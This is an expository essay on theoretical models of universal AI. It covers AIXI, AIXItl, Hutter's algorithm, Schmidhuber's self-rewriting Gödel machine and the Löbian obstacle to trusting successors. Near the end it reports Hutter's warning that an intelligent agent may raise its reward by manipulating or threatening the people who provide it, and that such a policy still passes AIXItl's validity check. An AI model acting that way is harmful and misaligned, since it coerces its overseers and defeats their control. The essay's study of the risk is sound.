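AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it performs an action and receives an observation and a reward. Since it does not know the environment, it considers every program q that could be producing the observations and rewards, and gives each the weight 2^-l(q). After a given history, the value of a policy p is

V(p) = the sum over q of 2^-l(q) · (future reward of p in environment q).

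The sum covers the programs that reproduce the history so far and includes future reward up to a chosen horizon. AIXI takes the next action of the policy with the highest value.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, a second program could use it to predict every action and act as an environment that gives no reward while AIXI does as predicted, and the full reward in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w. As cycles without reward accumulate, the value of AIXI's current policy falls towards zero and eventually below w. If the full reward is worth 1, deviating has a value of at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the first program computes its actions.

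Hutter had written that a program can at least produce a series of trial actions that eventually settles on the right one. Leike and Hutter show that this can fail when two actions have exactly the same value, because the program's estimates may never determine which to choose. The original definition for an infinite horizon also counts rewards only in futures that never end, and for some universal machines this rules out convergence even to a nearly optimal policy. With a revised definition, a program can converge to a policy within a small margin of the optimum.

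### How AIXItl chooses a policy

Considering only environments of at most l bits that run within t steps makes AIXI computable. Hutter found this version uninteresting in practice. The agent still has to work through every sequence of actions and observations up to the horizon. In chess, it would only be guaranteed to outplay programs that search the game tree by brute force in time t, which play very poorly.

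AIXItl limits the policies instead. In every cycle, each candidate policy produces an action and a rating, which is a number that estimates its own future reward. AIXItl performs the action with the highest rating. To keep bad policies from winning with inflated ratings, Hutter admits only valid approximations, which satisfy

rating of p ≤ V(p) in every cycle and after every history.

A policy can meet this condition even though no program can compute V(p). Rewards are never negative, so every environment either raises V(p) or leaves it unchanged. The policy can therefore simulate a few environments and ignore the rest. If a 10-bit environment reproduces the history and would give the policy a total reward of 50, it contributes 50/1,024, or just under 0.049. A rating of 0.048 is then below V(p), whatever the other environments contribute. With more computing time, the policy can include more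 environments and raise its rating.

Before its first action, AIXItl goes through all strings of l_P bits and keeps those that prove some policy to be a valid approximation. It discards policies longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs each remaining policy on the history for at most t steps and gives a rating of 0 to any that does not finish. The policies can store intermediate results from one cycle to the next.

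The setup takes on the order of l_P²·2^l_P steps, and each cycle takes on the order of 2^l·t. If proofs may have up to 1,000 bits, policies may have up to 100 bits and take up to a billion steps, and the hidden constants are 1, the setup takes about 10^307 steps and each cycle about 10^39. About 10^268 cycles would then take as many steps as the setup.

Hutter's optimality theorem covers every policy that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of validity of at most l_P bits. In every cycle, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any such policy. This follows directly from the selection rule. The theorem compares ratings, not rewards, and a valid policy may underrate itself. For example, policy A may rate itself 5 in one cycle and 0 in the next, although it would still earn 4. If policy B rates itself 1 in that second cycle and can earn no more than that,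 AIXItl switches from A to B and loses most of the reward for which it chose A.

Hutter lists the related problem that a policy may have to continue a strategy another policy began. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, and expects less trouble when the switch comes between games.

AIXItl's most serious limitation is that it passes over good policies that cannot justify their ratings. A strong chess program with no way to derive a safe estimate has to rate itself 0, so AIXItl selects a weak program with a proven rating of 0.01 instead. Hutter doubts that a policy can find good actions beyond a certain level of complexity without some process of justifying them, but he concedes that it may not be able to turn the justification into a good estimate in reasonable time. AIXItl also misses valid approximations that have no proof, or only proofs longer than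 l_P.

Some descriptions present AIXItl as a brute-force search for programs that predict the agent's observations well. This fits the version with limited environments better than the one Hutter adopted. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, likewise treats l and t as limits on environments, and proposes UCAI, a variant with neither limit. UCAI considers only environments written in a language in which every program halts. Longer programs get smaller weights, so a finite number of programs determines the value of an action to any desired precision. Small random changes to the weights make exact ties between actions almost impossible, which makes UCAI computable with probability 1.

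UCAI needs no proofs about policies, but it covers fewer environments than AIXI. UCAI's class of environments must exclude one that predicts UCAI's actions and rewards only deviations from its predictions, since otherwise the contradiction found by Leike and Hutter would apply. UCAI also has no fixed limit on its computing time per cycle.

### Can Hutter's algorithm remove the factor 2^l?

AIXItl and Hutter's algorithm have a similar design, in that both select the candidate program with the best proven bound. In AIXItl, the bound is a rating that never exceeds the program's expected reward, and in Hutter's algorithm it is an upper limit on the program's running time. AIXItl chooses among policies that act differently, while Hutter's algorithm chooses among programs that all compute the same function.

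In his 2002 paper, Hutter calls AIXItl a precursor of the new algorithm "in a special setting". In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a summary of the agent theory dated 16 December 2000, he compared AIXItl's factor 2^l to the one in Levin search and expected that removing it would be very difficult. He repeated this assessment in 2003 but added a footnote citing the 2002 paper as "an elegant *theoretical* solution", and noted that the additive constant becomes even larger. Whether the new algorithm is a solution depends on which function one chooses to compute as p*.

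Hutter's algorithm cannot implement AIXI, because no program is equivalent to AIXI. If the formal system proves only true statements, the proof search never finds a program to run, and the algorithm computes forever without choosing an action.

AIXItl with fixed limits can serve as p*, since Hutter's algorithm also handles a continuing stream of inputs and outputs. Every competing program must then provably choose the same action as AIXItl after every history. A policy that earns as much reward in much less time does not qualify if it ever acts differently.

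The factor 2^l would disappear if one policy provably had the highest rating after every history, because running that policy alone would be equivalent to running AIXItl. This is unlikely, because a policy of l bits can store a good plan for one particular kind of history, together with a high rating that a more general policy could not work out in t steps. Different policies will therefore tend to have the highest rating after different histories. If no other shortcut exists, Hutter's theorem guarantees only that the new algorithm is not much slower than AIXItl.

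The setup is no easier to avoid. A program could store the list of admitted policies, but a direct proof that the list is complete would have to go through all 2^l_P candidate proofs. The additive constant c_p grows exponentially with the length of that proof, so it would be far larger than the time the setup takes.

The theorem is more useful when faster programs provably choose the same actions. Suppose p* takes a position in a game and a search depth, and finds the best move by examining every line of play to that depth. Alpha–beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice, so it provably finds an equally good move and is often much faster, and Hutter's algorithm would eventually use it.

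Hutter's method could also help if AIXItl were modified to require a separate, quick program for rating each policy. The modified AIXItl would run all the rating programs side by side, then run only the policy with the highest rating. The exponential factor would multiply the time for the ratings but not the time for the action. This would save time only if good ratings took much less computation than good actions, and Hutter's remarks on justification suggest that they rarely do.

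### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter's colleague at IDSIA, proposed a design in which the proof search can improve itself. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes, starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function such as expected future reward. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

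utility of switching to the new program at time t₁ > utility of continuing with the current code.

If it finds one in time, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, such a rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another rewrite. The proof is short. Continuing with the current code includes the option of switching later, so the inequality already covers later rewrites.

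Schmidhuber's main criticism of Hutter's algorithm and AIXItl is that their proof searchers are fixed, so they can never reduce their own enormous constants. A Gödel machine can, if it proves that the change is useful. He also objects that they ignore the time the search takes. He gives the example of an environment that rewards an agent for repeatedly pressing a lever. AIXItl would first complete its setup and receive no reward in the meantime. A Gödel machine that started with AIXItl as its problem solver could find a short proof that it should stop the setup and press the lever.

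This example shows a weakness of guarantees that hold only up to constants. But the Gödel machine has no guarantee about how soon it will find its first useful rewrite. Until then it depends on its initial searcher, which is a form of Levin search and has a large constant factor of its own. The bound in Hutter's theorem includes the time spent on the proof search, in c_p, and his algorithm limits the search to a tenth of the running time.

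The initial searcher is nevertheless better than a plain listing of proofs, because it searches through programs that write proofs and so finds a long proof early if a short program can produce it. If a 50-bit program writes a 1,000-bit proof in a million steps, Levin search needs on the order of 10^21 steps, compared with about 10^307 for the listing. Hutter's algorithm could use the same method without losing its guarantee. Any proof can be written by a program that contains it, so the search would still reach every proof.

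Schmidhuber also objects that Hutter's algorithm requires a proof that a program is correct on all inputs, even when only one input matters. This is wasteful for a single computation, but when the same problem has to be solved for many inputs, one general proof covers them all.

The Gödel machine is also limited by what it can prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove any rewrite useful. He compares this to Blum's theorem and replies that humans "cannot do much either" if no proof exists. But people often adopt methods without such a proof, as they did with the number field sieve for factoring.

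### Relying on a successor's proofs

A more specific difficulty arises when a machine considers a successor that will also act on proofs. Suppose a Gödel machine could replace its proof searcher with one that finds the same proofs twice as fast. Schmidhuber expects that such a speed-up may be easy to justify. It may be easy to prove that the new searcher finds the same proofs, but the machine must also prove that acting on them sooner is better. The natural argument is that the successor will rewrite itself only after proving the rewrite useful, so the rewrite will be useful. This argument requires the step from "the system proves this statement" to "this statement is true".

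Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, severely restricts this inference. For a formal system S that includes basic arithmetic, it states:

if S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S proves φ.

S can therefore prove "if S proves φ, then φ" only if S proves φ. If φ is a contradiction, the theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is also why the system cannot certify Hutter's algorithm.

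Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the resulting problem for self-modifying agents the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. An agent could avoid it by predicting each of its successor's actions, but then the successor would be of little use. The task of trusting a more capable successor without predicting its individual actions is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, if its own system proves the weaker one reliable. Each generation must then use weaker axioms than the last. The agent can instead limit the successor to proofs of at most n bits and check them all in advance, but the number of candidate proofs doubles with each additional bit.

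Some rewrites avoid this obstacle. In the lever example, the machine only has to prove that pressing the lever earns the maximum reward and that waiting earns less. Schmidhuber notes that in such environments the machine may even delete its proof searcher. Rewrites that keep the searcher and depend on its future proofs are harder to justify.

Hutter's algorithm does not face this problem while it runs. Its proof searcher is fixed, which Schmidhuber criticises, so the algorithm never has to prove itself reliable, and its users instead have to accept the axioms.

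### Program search and understanding

Levin search, AIXItl and Hutter's algorithm all search through every possible program and use the best ones they find. Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, similarly simulates a market in which all possible trading programs bet on the statements. One can often prove such methods optimal in some sense, because the search already includes any rival program. But they are extremely slow and give little insight into how to solve the problem. Levin search may find a fast program for a puzzle without showing why the program works, whether it will fail on rare cases, or whether it exploits a flaw in the test.

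Hutter's algorithm is just as slow, but the other objections apply to it only in part. Every program it runs has been proved correct for all inputs, so rare cases are not a danger if the axioms are sound. A program also cannot be selected by exploiting a flawed test of its answers, although it will reproduce any mistake in p*. People can read the proof, but it may explain little. For example, multiplying out a large identity shows that a method for multiplying matrices is correct, but not how anyone could have thought of it.

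The proofs in AIXItl show only that a policy does not overrate itself. They do not restrict how it earns its reward. Hutter warns that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who give them, and a policy that does this can still be a valid approximation.

Work on language models has returned to Levin's setting, in which a program can check each answer. Achille and Soatto extend his guarantee from ordinary programs to systems that move from step to step at random, such as a language model that writes out its reasoning. They show that training can speed up such a system by at most a factor of 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information the training data share with the solution. They also warn that a model with unlimited computing power and access to a checker can become a "savant", which solves problems by brute force without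 learning anything it can reuse.

Process A, the part of Hutter's algorithm that lists proofs, does not search faster for a proof about sorting after finding one about matrix multiplication. A trained prover could use what the two proofs have in common. If existing mathematics shared 900 bits of information with a 1,000-bit proof, training could at best reduce the search factor from 2^1000 to 2^100. That is still about 10^30, so a practical search would need training data that contained almost all the information in the proof.
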